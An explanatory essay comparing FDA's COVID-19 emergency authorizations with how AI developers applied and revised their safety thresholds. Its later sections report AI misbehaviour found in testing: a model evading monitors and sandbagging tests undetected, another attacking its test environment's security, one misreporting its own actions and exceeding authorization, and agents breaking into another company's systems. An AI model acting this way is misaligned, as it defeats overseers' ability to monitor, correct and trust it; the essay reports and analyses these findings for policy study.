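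FDA authorized plasma on August 23. Two randomized trials had reported by then, and neither had found a significant benefit, though both had stopped early. FDA relied heavily on comparisons among Mayo's patients, all of whom had received plasma. Those who got it sooner, or got plasma with more antibodies, had died less often. But patients treated early may differ from those treated late in many other ways, and care was improving month by month.

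At the White House announcement, FDA commissioner Stephen Hahn claimed that plasma would save 35 of every 100 patients treated. Of every 100 patients who received plasma, 25 died within a month, so his claim could be true only if about 60 in 100 would have died without it. FDA's legal finding was only that plasma "may be effective", but Trump told the public that the agency had found it "safe and very effective", according to The Scientist's *FDA Gives Plasma Go-Ahead to Treat COVID-19, Experts Skeptical*.

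Reporters had trouble working out where the 35 came from. ABS-CBN News' *US health official apologizes for touting false plasma data* reported the better explanation, from an FDA spokeswoman, that the figure compared patients who received high and low levels of antibodies. In Mayo's preliminary paper, 8.9% of the high-antibody group and 13.7% of the low-antibody group died within a week, which is 35% fewer deaths in relative terms but about five fewer per 100 patients. KUOW's *FDA's Hahn Apologizes For Overselling Plasma's Benefits As A COVID-19 Treatment* instead traced the figure to a comparison of early and late treatment, in which 9% and 12% of patients had died after a week, but that is a relative reduction of 25%.

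Hahn apologized the next day for confusing a relative reduction with an absolute one, and called the criticism "entirely justified". His correction did not address the larger problem that both groups had received plasma. If weak plasma did harm, strong plasma could seem beneficial by comparison without helping anyone.

FDA's written instructions to doctors were much more careful than its commissioner's statements. FDA told them that the evidence did not come from well-controlled randomized trials, that plasma was not a new standard of care, and that they should enrol patients in the trials still under way.

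Villa, in *Clinical Memorandum*, reviewed the newer evidence for FDA in early 2021. The agency had reanalysed more than 20,000 of Mayo's patients and found that those who received high-antibody plasma had a 7% lower risk of death than those who received weaker plasma. The advantage was now very small, though this analysis covered a broader group than the one behind the original 35% figure. Villa concluded that weak plasma no longer met even the "may be effective" standard, and FDA limited the EUA to high-antibody plasma that February.

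High-antibody plasma did not reduce deaths among hospital patients either. RECOVERY enrolled more than 11,000 people in its plasma comparison and found no improvement in survival. *Convalescent plasma for hospitalized patients with COVID-19* pooled trials of high-antibody plasma covering 15,301 patients. Those who received it had 0.97 times the risk of death of those who did not (95% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.02), which rules out a benefit anywhere near 35%.

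Plasma was useful mostly for people not yet in hospital. In an Argentine trial of 160 older people, 16% of those who got antibody-rich plasma within three days of their first symptoms became severely ill, compared with 31% on placebo. In a larger American trial, published in 2022, early plasma cut hospital admissions from 6.3% to 2.9%. The Mayo programme had mostly treated people after their own immune systems had started making antibodies. With a good trial in spring 2020, doctors might have given scarce plasma to the people it could help.

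### Bamlanivimab

Bamlanivimab, from the drug company Eli Lilly, is a manufactured antibody that attaches to the COVID-19 virus. The FDA authorized it on November 9, 2020, for people with mild or moderate cases who were at high risk of becoming severely ill.

The evidence was better than for plasma because it came from a randomized, placebo-controlled trial, but the trial was Phase II and its primary endpoint was viral load. Only one of three doses, 2,800 milligrams, lowered viral load significantly, and FDA authorized a different dose, 700 milligrams. The agency gave more weight to a secondary result. Among high-risk patients, 7 of 69 on placebo went to hospital or an emergency room, compared with 4 of 136 on any dose of the drug. The authorization therefore depended heavily on 11 patients in a group that investigators singled out after the trial.

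FDA's guess was probably right at the time. In a later trial, bamlanivimab combined with a second antibody reduced hospital admissions and deaths from 7.0% to 2.1%. But by mid-March 2021, variants that bamlanivimab alone probably could not block made up about 20% of the virus samples sequenced by American laboratories, up from about 5% two months earlier. On April 16, FDA revoked the authorization for bamlanivimab alone at Lilly's request. By then, antibody combinations that still worked were available.

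This failure differed from hydroxychloroquine's because the original result had gone out of date in five months, rather than being overturned by a trial. FDA noticed because laboratories were tracking the variants.

### Antibody tests

An antibody test looks for signs of a past infection. In spring 2020, officials hoped these tests would show how far the virus had spread, and some employers hoped to use them to decide who could safely return to work.

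FDA had just received heavy criticism for being too strict with tests for the virus itself. In February it had required laboratories to get an EUA before using their own. The government's official test was faulty, and for several weeks the country could barely detect the epidemic. On March 16 FDA was much more lenient with antibody tests. Companies could sell them without an EUA if they checked the accuracy themselves, notified the agency and stated on the label that FDA had not reviewed the test.

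More than a hundred tests reached the market within weeks. Many were inaccurate, and some sellers falsely claimed to have FDA's approval. On May 4 the agency reversed the policy. Commercial makers now had to apply for an EUA and submit their data within ten working days. FDA also required tests to correctly identify at least 90% of people with antibodies (sensitivity) and at least 95% of people without them (specificity).

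Those figures sound high, but they can still produce more false positives than true ones. Suppose 10,000 people take a test that just meets the standard, and 5% of them have antibodies:

| | Have antibodies | No antibodies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 450 | 475 | 925 |
| Test negative | 50 | 9,025 | 9,075 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Only 450 of the 925 people who test positive, or 49%, have antibodies. An employer that relied on a positive result would be wrong about half the time. A survey that didn't correct for these errors would estimate that 9.25% of people have antibodies, nearly double the true figure.

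If 30% of people had antibodies, 89% of positive results would be correct, so the same test would be much more useful in a badly affected city. A second, independent test can also help. If everyone who tested positive took another test of the same quality, about 94% of those who tested positive both times would have antibodies.

FDA applied its minimum for antibody tests only to the estimated accuracy, whereas its vaccine criterion also covered the lower end of the confidence interval. The government's own evaluations of antibody tests used 80 samples without antibodies. A test that correctly gave negative results for 76 of them would have an estimated specificity of 95%, but its true specificity could plausibly be 88%. In that case, only 28% of the positive results in the example would be right.

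Jeffrey Shuren and Timothy Stenzel, the FDA officials responsible for the policy, wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021 that it had been flawed and that, knowing what they knew by then, they would not have let companies sell antibody tests without FDA's review. They also valued the independent evaluations the government had arranged at the National Cancer Institute. Until those results arrived, FDA had relied largely on the sellers' own figures.

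### When early access gets in the way of a trial

When FDA authorized hydroxychloroquine, the epidemiologist Jerome Hoffman warned in Lenzer's article that wide use could make the drug harder to test, as had happened with Makena. That August, researchers running plasma trials had the same worry about plasma.

It is hard to say how much damage the EUAs did. *Mortality outcomes with hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine in COVID-19* found that many trials were struggling to recruit or had stopped early, but this was partly because cases fell in some places and bad news about the drug put people off. There were also too many small trials. The 14 unpublished trials that the researchers could include had 1,308 patients in total, an average of 93 each, while RECOVERY alone had 4,716.

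The clearest loss of evidence was in the American plasma programme. A trial would need about 8,400 patients, half of them in a control group, to have a 90% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 25% to 22%. That is less than a tenth of the number who received plasma through Mayo. If doctors had randomized one patient in ten and given plasma to the other nine, the United States could have learned by the summer whether plasma reduced deaths.

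Senefeld and colleagues explain that the organizers chose access because trials were too slow to set up and often excluded the sickest patients. Doctors could ask FDA for permission one patient at a time, but one New York institution had to file 45 applications in two weeks. The Mayo programme reached all 50 states, including places with no trial. It usefully showed that serious side effects were rare, but it didn't establish whether anyone should have the treatment.

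The EUA then made it even harder to learn from these patients. Once doctors could give plasma without enrolling anyone, Mayo closed the programme and stopped collecting the standard forms that recorded each patient's outcome. *Passive Immunity Trial for Our Nation (PassITON)*, the protocol for an American plasma trial, notes that hundreds of thousands of people received plasma outside trials.

Britain took the opposite approach. The RECOVERY trial enrolled its first patient on March 19, 2020, nine days before FDA authorized hydroxychloroquine. According to *Lopinavir–ritonavir in patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19 (RECOVERY)*, the trial ran in 176 hospitals and compared several treatments at once with the same usual care. The main outcome was whether the patient was alive after 28 days, which busy doctors could record on a short form. Britain's chief medical officers urged hospitals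 to enrol patients and discouraged them from using unproven treatments outside trials.

By March 2022 the RECOVERY trial had reported results for ten treatments. Four reduced deaths, at least in some patients: the cheap steroid dexamethasone, two other drugs that suppress the immune response, and a combination of manufactured antibodies. The other six did not, including hydroxychloroquine and plasma. Nobody could have identified the four with confidence beforehand. Dexamethasone cut deaths among patients on ventilators from 41% to 29%, and British doctors began using it routinely on June 16, 2020, the day the result was announced.

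Patients and doctors in RECOVERY knew who was getting which treatment, a weakness that matters less when the outcome is death. The trial also tested plasma only in hospital, so it missed the benefit of earlier treatment. Britain could organize the trial through its national health service, while American hospitals belong to thousands of separate owners. But the US government was already paying for a national plasma programme with a single protocol and a central website, so it had much of what it needed to run a trial.

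### The cost of waiting

A regulator can also cause deaths by approving drugs too slowly. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the law requiring proof of effectiveness had halved the number of new drugs and harmed patients more than it helped them. An agency has a reason to be too cautious, because the victims of a bad drug are visible and may sue, while people who die waiting for a good one usually never know it could have saved them.

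On November 5, 2021, Pfizer announced that it would stop enrolling patients in a trial of its Covid antiviral pill Paxlovid because the drug worked so well. Among high-risk patients treated within three days of their first symptoms, 0.8% on the drug went to hospital or died, compared with 7.0% on placebo. Pfizer applied for an EUA 11 days later, and FDA granted it on December 22. Until then, almost nobody outside a trial could get the drug, even though the evidence was too strong to keep giving people a placebo. At those rates, every 10,000 courses would have prevented about 600 hospitalizations or deaths. Pfizer had few courses to ship that autumn, which limits the harm FDA's 36-day review could have done but doesn't eliminate it.

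Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on how likely the treatment is to work. Suppose 10,000 patients a week enter hospital and 25% die. A treatment that works would cut this to 22%, saving 300 lives a week, and one that does harm would raise it to 27%, causing 200 more deaths. If doctors have to choose between treating everyone and treating no one, treating everyone saves lives on average only if the chance that the treatment works is above 40%. That chance was close to 100% for Paxlovid in November 2021 but unknown for hydroxychloroquine in March 2020.

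Instead of treating everyone or no one, doctors can randomize, so that half the patients get the treatment immediately and everyone who falls ill later benefits from the result. With 10,000 patients a week, a trial could enroll the 8,400 it needed in under a week if every hospital took part, and in about two months if one patient in ten did. The argument that delay kills is therefore strongest after a good trial has finished, and much weaker as a reason to skip the trial.

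FDA seems to have accepted this for vaccines. In October 2020, it told makers that an EUA would require at least one Phase III trial showing safety and efficacy "in a clear and compelling manner". This standard was stricter than the law required, and FDA chose it for a product that it expected to give to millions of healthy people. It had authorized plasma only two months earlier.

### How the authorizations ended

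| Product | Authorized | Later evidence | End of the EUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydroxychloroquine | March 28, 2020 | No fewer deaths | Revoked June 15, 2020 |
| Convalescent plasma | August 23, 2020 | No survival benefit in hospital, some benefit when given early | Narrowed twice in 2021, revoked August 27, 2025 |
| Bamlanivimab alone | November 9, 2020 | New variants resisted it | Revoked April 16, 2021 |
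| Pfizer's vaccine | December 11, 2020 | Protection against severe illness, weaker protection against infection | Licensed in stages from August 2021, remaining EUA revoked August 27, 2025 |
| Johnson & Johnson's vaccine | February 27, 2021 | Rare blood clots, some of them fatal | Restricted May 2022, revoked June 2023 |

The Johnson & Johnson vaccine had passed a large randomized trial, but the clots affected only about three people per million doses, too few for a trial of that size to measure. FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found the problem by monitoring people after vaccination, the one kind of data collection that section 564 requires. They paused the vaccine for ten days in April 2021, and FDA later restricted it mainly to adults who could not or would not take a different vaccine.

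Plasma took the longest route. FDA first authorized it for everyone in hospital with COVID-19. In December 2021 the agency limited it to patients with weakened immune systems, according to FDA's *EUA Revocation Memo Template*, the internal memo that recommended ending the EUA. FDA gave plasma ordinary approval by licensing it for that small group in December 2024, more than four years after the first authorization. FDA (2025) then revoked the EUA because few people were using it and the licensed product could meet the need.

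None of these EUAs expired when the general public health emergency ended in May 2023, because the health secretary had kept the separate section 564 declaration in force. FDA revoked the vaccines' remaining authorizations, along with plasma's, on August 27, 2025. It licensed that season's vaccines for people aged 65 and over and for younger people with a condition that put them at higher risk. Children under 5 could no longer get Pfizer's vaccine, which had been available to them only through the EUA. Moderna's licence covered children that young only if they were at higher risk.

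Since then, COVID-19 vaccines in the United States have needed an ordinary licence. Pfizer and BioNTech abandoned their new placebo-controlled trial in spring 2026 for lack of volunteers. By then, Americans had been able to get the vaccine for more than five years, and most had already had it.

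## What happened when AI models reached their developers' thresholds?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google wrote their thresholds before any product came near them, as FDA did with its 50% figure for vaccines. By 2025 their models were getting close, and the companies had to decide whether a particular model had crossed a threshold defined mostly in words. They often responded by adding safeguards, but they also rewrote several of the thresholds, and Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training if its safeguards fell behind.

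### Anthropic's early numbers

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with stricter safeguards than the last. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, would need ASL-3 safeguards against misuse and theft. The original text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required the company to pause training more powerful models if its models advanced faster than its safeguards.

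The 2023 policy set several numerical requirements. Staff had to test models every three months and whenever "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in training methods, grew fourfold. They also had to devote 1% of compute to elicitation and leave a 6× buffer, so that the tests were meant to alert them while a model still needed six times as much effective compute to become dangerous.

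The buffer was meant to stop a model from becoming dangerous between two tests. A model that only just avoided setting off the alarm would need six times its current effective compute to be dangerous, but by the next test it could have only four times as much.

However, nobody knew how to measure the buffer. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that its tests in one area had not been designed to measure it, because the company could not confidently predict what a larger model would be able to do. Staff relied on rough predictions instead. They also finished one round of tests three days late, replaced some of the tasks named in the policy, and left out basic elicitation techniques such as letting the model reason step by step. Anthropic judged that each of these lapses posed at most a minimal risk.

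That was probably right for the models of 2024, but the buffer shows that a numerical threshold also needs a way to measure the quantity. FDA could hold vaccine makers to 50% efficacy because a trial can measure it, while Anthropic had no way to measure the quantity for which it had set a precise figure.

### From fixed tests to arguments

In October 2024, Anthropic removed the 6× buffer and the 1% rule in version 2.0 of the policy. It also stopped using "prespecified evaluations", according to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Staff would instead make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic explained that fixed tests could miss new risks or indicate danger too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance.

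An affirmative case helps because the developer has to argue that a model is safe instead of waiting for a test to prove it dangerous. A weak test should then count against the developer. But Anthropic's staff now choose the evidence after seeing the results, and Anthropic decides whether the argument is good enough.

Anthropic loosened other parts of the policy too. The 2023 version required stricter safeguards for a model that could survive and copy itself without human help. In version 2.0 this ability became a "checkpoint" that led only to more testing and faster preparation, because Anthropic had concluded that the ability, at the level first proposed, did not require ASL-3 safeguards. In March 2025 the company dropped a commitment to write the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below.

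### The first safeguards, in May 2025

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The company could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons, though it had not concluded that the model had done so. The safeguards included classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content, and tighter security to make the model harder to steal.

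Anthropic's experience is good evidence that a written threshold can change what a company does. Anthropic credits its policy with pushing it to develop better classifiers, and it found the safeguards feasible at a reasonable cost. Because it acted without waiting for certainty, it also avoided letting a weak test clear a dangerous model.

But Anthropic had narrowed the security requirement just over a week earlier. The policy already didn't require ASL-3 security to stop the most sophisticated employees working for a foreign state. Version 2.2 extended this exception to all sophisticated insiders and to any insider under a state's control. Anthropic argued that people seeking help with a weapon were more likely to trick the public model than to steal a copy, and that few employees could steal one. This is plausible, but Anthropic could make the change on its own, while a drug sponsor would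 need the regulator's agreement to change a requirement days before it had to meet it.

### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

A different threshold at Anthropic applied to models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On February 10, 2026, the company announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that ruling out that capability was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

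Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0. The company no longer promised to pause whenever its safeguards fell short, and it separated what it would do itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organization GovAI, notes that some of these recommendations had been Anthropic's own commitments in the old policy. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic still commits to at least ASL-3 protections. For automated research, it commits to pursuing goals in a "Frontier Safety Roadmap", which it can revise.

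Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. The first was what it called a "zone of ambiguity", in which its models had come close to some thresholds but tests could not show whether they had crossed them. The company had helped run a laboratory trial to learn more about biological risk, but such trials took so long that stronger models were available by the time they finished. Anthropic could still add safeguards as a precaution, but it could not give governments or rivals clear evidence that they should do the same.

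Another reason Anthropic gave was that governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. It also doubted that any company could meet the strictest requirements alone. It cited RAND, a US research institute, which had concluded in a report that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

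A worry about competitors was behind all this. Anthropic argued that if one company paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would be unable to keep doing safety research. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

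Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic no longer promised to hold back a potentially unsafe model if somebody else had released one first. He asked why anyone else should make that commitment if Anthropic couldn't. In a second essay, he argued that the new policy rests on trust, because it asks for a "strong argument" instead of a particular result and Anthropic can change it at any time. He still expected the policy to have some influence on the company, mainly through the risk reports that Anthropic must now publish every three to six months.

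Anthropic's argument is stronger for some safeguards than for others. The company can't build defences against the world's best hackers without a government's help, so a promise to wait for those defences might have meant stopping indefinitely. But it had found ASL-3 manageable, and it could have kept a promise to pause for safeguards of that kind. Vaccine makers accepted a strict standard in 2020 partly because it applied to all their rivals. Anthropic seems to have come to a similar view of shared standards, since it now recommends that third parties judge developers' safety arguments.

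Anthropic has kept two narrower commitments to delay. The first applies if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic would then wait until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. This commitment would almost never apply in a close race. The second applies if every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, has strong safety measures. Anthropic must then match those measures, and delay its own models until it can.

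The other companies' frameworks allow similar flexibility. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Google warned in its 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

### The automated-research threshold

Under Anthropic's policy, a model is "highly capable" if it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic worries about this ability because faster AI research could bring every other danger sooner. Crossing the threshold also triggers outside review of a risk report if Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. The threshold's placement therefore matters, and Anthropic has moved or clarified it several times.

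| Version | How Anthropic described the threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | A model can significantly advance AI development |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Two levels: fully automating entry-level research, and dramatically speeding up AI progress |
| 3.0, February 2026 | AI compresses two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1, April 2026 | The doubling refers to progress in AI capabilities, not to researchers' productivity |
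| 3.4, July 2026 | AI that merely offsets a slowdown from other causes does not count as a doubling |

Under version 3.4, a model reaches the threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also reaches the threshold if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase.

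In Anthropic's example, effective compute increases ninefold in a normal year. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity might produce a much smaller increase, because progress also depends on things like the supply of chips.

Suppose progress would have slowed to threefold a year without AI's help, but AI keeps it at ninefold. Two years of threefold progress equal one year of ninefold progress, so AI has doubled the rate compared with what would have happened otherwise. Under its July revision, Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, which requires double the fastest rate the company has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Anthropic reasons that a steady trend is likely to stay steady, and that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway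 improvement.

That reasoning is sound if runaway improvement is the only concern. But a company that depends on AI for half of its progress may already find it hard to check the AI's work, even if progress hasn't sped up. The revision also made the threshold harder to cross, or at least ruled out a reading that would have made it easier. The statisticians who changed the endpoint of the remdesivir trial did not know how any patient had fared. Anthropic's staff work with its models every day, so they can't revise this threshold without some idea of whether the models have crossed it.

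Anthropic publishes and explains each revision, so outsiders can see how the threshold changes. It also admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### OpenAI and Astra

OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds have been more stable. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. It reaches Critical in either of two ways:

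- It can find unknown flaws of every severity and build working attacks on them, in "many hardened real-world critical systems", without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a broad goal.

OpenAI did not define "many" or "hardened" numerically. In summer 2026, it had to decide whether they applied to Astra, a model it was preparing to release.

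OpenAI was already dealing with an accident in which AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test of hacking ability. Astra was not involved. OpenAI immediately stopped its research models from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then let some of the work resume under new controls. It also paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release.

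On August 6, after a few days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and announced this the next day. Treating Astra as Critical meant applying safeguards during development too. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company encrypted saved copies of the model, monitored it whenever it used tools, and required it to pass tests of its behaviour before staff could use it. Work that didn't meet the new rules had to stop until it complied.

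OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated August 18, reported that a significant number of these projects were still paused, as was the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run. The new monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored. If the system raised its most serious alarm, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI restarted the large training run on August 28.

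Not all of these delays came from the threshold. The two-week pause followed the break-in at Hugging Face, and OpenAI might have ordered it even without a framework. The Critical finding, however, required Astra's developers to meet stricter rules before they could continue. OpenAI acted before it was sure that Astra had crossed the threshold, as Anthropic had done with its own model in 2025.

The evidence that Astra was Critical was strong. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser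 and ran commands on the computer. It also gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account.

A browser and an operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems, so OpenAI still had to use its judgment. It chose the more cautious reading and declared Astra Critical on September 1.

### Was Astra safe enough to release?

On the same day, OpenAI announced that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after it first reported that Astra might be Critical.

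OpenAI had evidence for this judgment too. In a set of attempts to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking tasks in which they could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol tried this in 56% of the tests when run without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged these limits would also block some legitimate work to fix security flaws.

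But OpenAI's announcements in August and September give no refusal rate that Astra had to reach. A refusal rate of 91.5% is a big improvement, but an attacker who tried ten times, with an independent 8.5% chance of success each time, would have a 59% chance of getting through at least once. For this reason, OpenAI has other defences, including classifiers and the monitoring of suspicious accounts. Without a figure set in advance for the whole system, outsiders can't tell whether Astra passed easily, barely passed, or would have passed with a refusal rate of 80%.

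However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's. When testers told Astra to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded, and it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught. OpenAI was relying on similar monitors as a second line of defence in case Astra misbehaved. The company argued that Astra was less likely than Sol to break security rules in the first place. Six days after the release, it added a warning to the system card that seeing no failures in its tests did not establish that the model was reliable everywhere.

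OpenAI disclosed the bad result and delayed Astra to strengthen its safeguards, and none of this shows that it was wrong to release the model. But a drug sponsor must say beforehand how much benefit would outweigh a known harm, or leave that decision to a regulator. OpenAI itself weighed better behaviour against weaker monitoring, after seeing both results.

### The model OpenAI did not release

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had planned to release it the following month in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool.

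*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said GPT-6.1 had done worse than its predecessor on two tests. One measured whether the model did only what it was authorized to do, and the other whether it reported its own actions accurately.

Neither result involved a capability threshold. GPT-6.1 failed on its behaviour, so OpenAI was deciding whether the model was safe enough to release. It rejected a product it had wanted to sell, which shows that companies sometimes enforce their own standards even without a regulator.

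The reported comparison resembles a drug trial that tests whether a new treatment is worse than an old one. A developer that refuses to release any model that behaves worse than its predecessor avoids bio-creep, the gradual decline across successive products that FDA feared with vaccines. But the developer also needs to know that the earlier model was safe enough, and how large a drop should block a release. Test scores vary by chance, so a rule against any drop would sometimes block a better model.

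In August, OpenAI announced that it would revise its Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as release and to go beyond the existing thresholds. It released GPT-6.2 in November.

### Google's early warning

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels" and an earlier alert that works like Anthropic's old buffer. In the February 2025 version, a model reached the first critical level for cybersecurity if its help could cut the cost of major attacks by a factor of ten or more. This was one of the few AI thresholds to contain a number.

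Gemini 2.5 Pro set off the alert in 2025. Google judged that the model had not reached the critical level, but that a later version might within months. Google released the model and sped up its work on safeguards. An alert gives a company time to prepare, but it leaves the hard decision about the critical level for later.

Google published a third version of the framework in September 2025. It replaced the tenfold figure with a test of whether a model could help with attacks enough to cause additional harm on a severe scale, and it added a level for models that could manipulate people's beliefs and behaviour. In November, Google judged that Gemini 3 Pro had reached none of the critical levels. The new wording is closer to what Google cares about, since a tenfold cut in the cost of a trivial attack might not matter. But it is harder for outsiders to check, because they would have to estimate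 how much harm a model would add.

### Did a threshold trigger Anthropic's 2026 pause?

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several delays. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes his explanation of two of them. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". It had also limited its staff's use of one model while it continued testing and improved its monitoring.

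In the third delay, Anthropic postponed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks to improve security and the models' behaviour, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Amodei said the decision was proactive and did not follow an incident, and that the delay could last longer if Anthropic wasn't satisfied by January. News reports often merged this delay with the pause on release, which *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) also described.

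Neither CyberScoop nor Nolan reports that a model had crossed a written threshold, and version 3.4 of the policy does not appear to contain one that would have required these delays. The policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for sabotage by AI systems and for automated research, but none for cyberattacks. For weapons, Anthropic commits to classifiers at least as robust as its first ones from 2025, a lower standard than the one Amodei was describing. The two clauses that would force Anthropic to delay cover only models that can automate research, and they apply only if Anthropic is clearly ahead or if all its competitors with such models have strong safety measures.

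Anthropic seems to have paused on its own judgment, which its policy allows. Since April 2026, the policy has explicitly permitted pauses that it does not require.

Anthropic's pause and OpenAI's in August both weaken Anthropic's earlier argument that a company can't realistically stop while its rivals continue. Both companies held back work without waiting for the rest of the industry. Investors did not punish Anthropic at first, since its shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. But these delays lasted weeks, and the old pledge could have required a much longer one.

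In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the industry needs to slow down, though he thinks stopping altogether is neither possible nor desirable. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it believed that AI could not be built safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't.

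The FDA published its criteria for vaccines, so outsiders could check its decisions against them. If Anthropic decides in January that its classifiers are good enough to end the pause, outsiders won't be able to do the same unless the company publishes a standard first.

### What the law requires

Three sets of rules now require developers to write thresholds down, though they leave the developers to choose most of the content.

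The most detailed set of rules is the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognized way to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed. For each serious risk, a signatory must define measurable "risk tiers" based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. The company must also estimate when its models will reach the next tier, and it may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a safety margin.

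The rule about an unreached tier is close to pre-specification because it requires a signatory to describe the next danger before its model reaches that tier. Anthropic abandoned a similar commitment in its policy in March 2025. The signatory still decides where to set each tier and which risks are acceptable.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies most strictly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 calculations. These developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. If they change it significantly, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. Each violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million.

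SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. OpenAI's own definition of severe harm starts far higher, at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. The law requires a developer to have a policy and tell the truth about it, but doesn't forbid the developer to release a model that poses a catastrophic risk. The honesty requirement gives companies a reason to write vague policies, since a regulator can more easily prove that a company broke a precise promise. Anthropic addresses the law in a separate compliance framework, and its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary.

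New York came closer to setting a legal threshold for release. The version of the RAISE Act that the state's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on changes that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. From January 1, 2027, large developers in New York must publish their frameworks and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours.

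In each decision below, the developer judged its own model. The written thresholds influenced several of these decisions, but the two clearest refusals to release a model, the withholding of GPT-6.1 and Anthropic's pause in November, do not appear to have come from a published threshold.

| Episode | Was the criterion written first? | Was it numerical? | Who judged it? | Did it change the decision? |
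|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and weapons, May 2025 | Yes | No | Anthropic | Yes, Anthropic added ASL-3 safeguards |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and cyberattacks, 2025 | Yes | Partly, a tenfold cut in attackers' costs | Google | Google released the model but sped up work on safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and automated research, February 2026 | Yes | No | Anthropic | No, Anthropic judged that the model fell short of the threshold |
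| Astra's Critical finding, August 2026 | Yes | No | OpenAI | Yes, OpenAI tightened its controls and paused some internal work |
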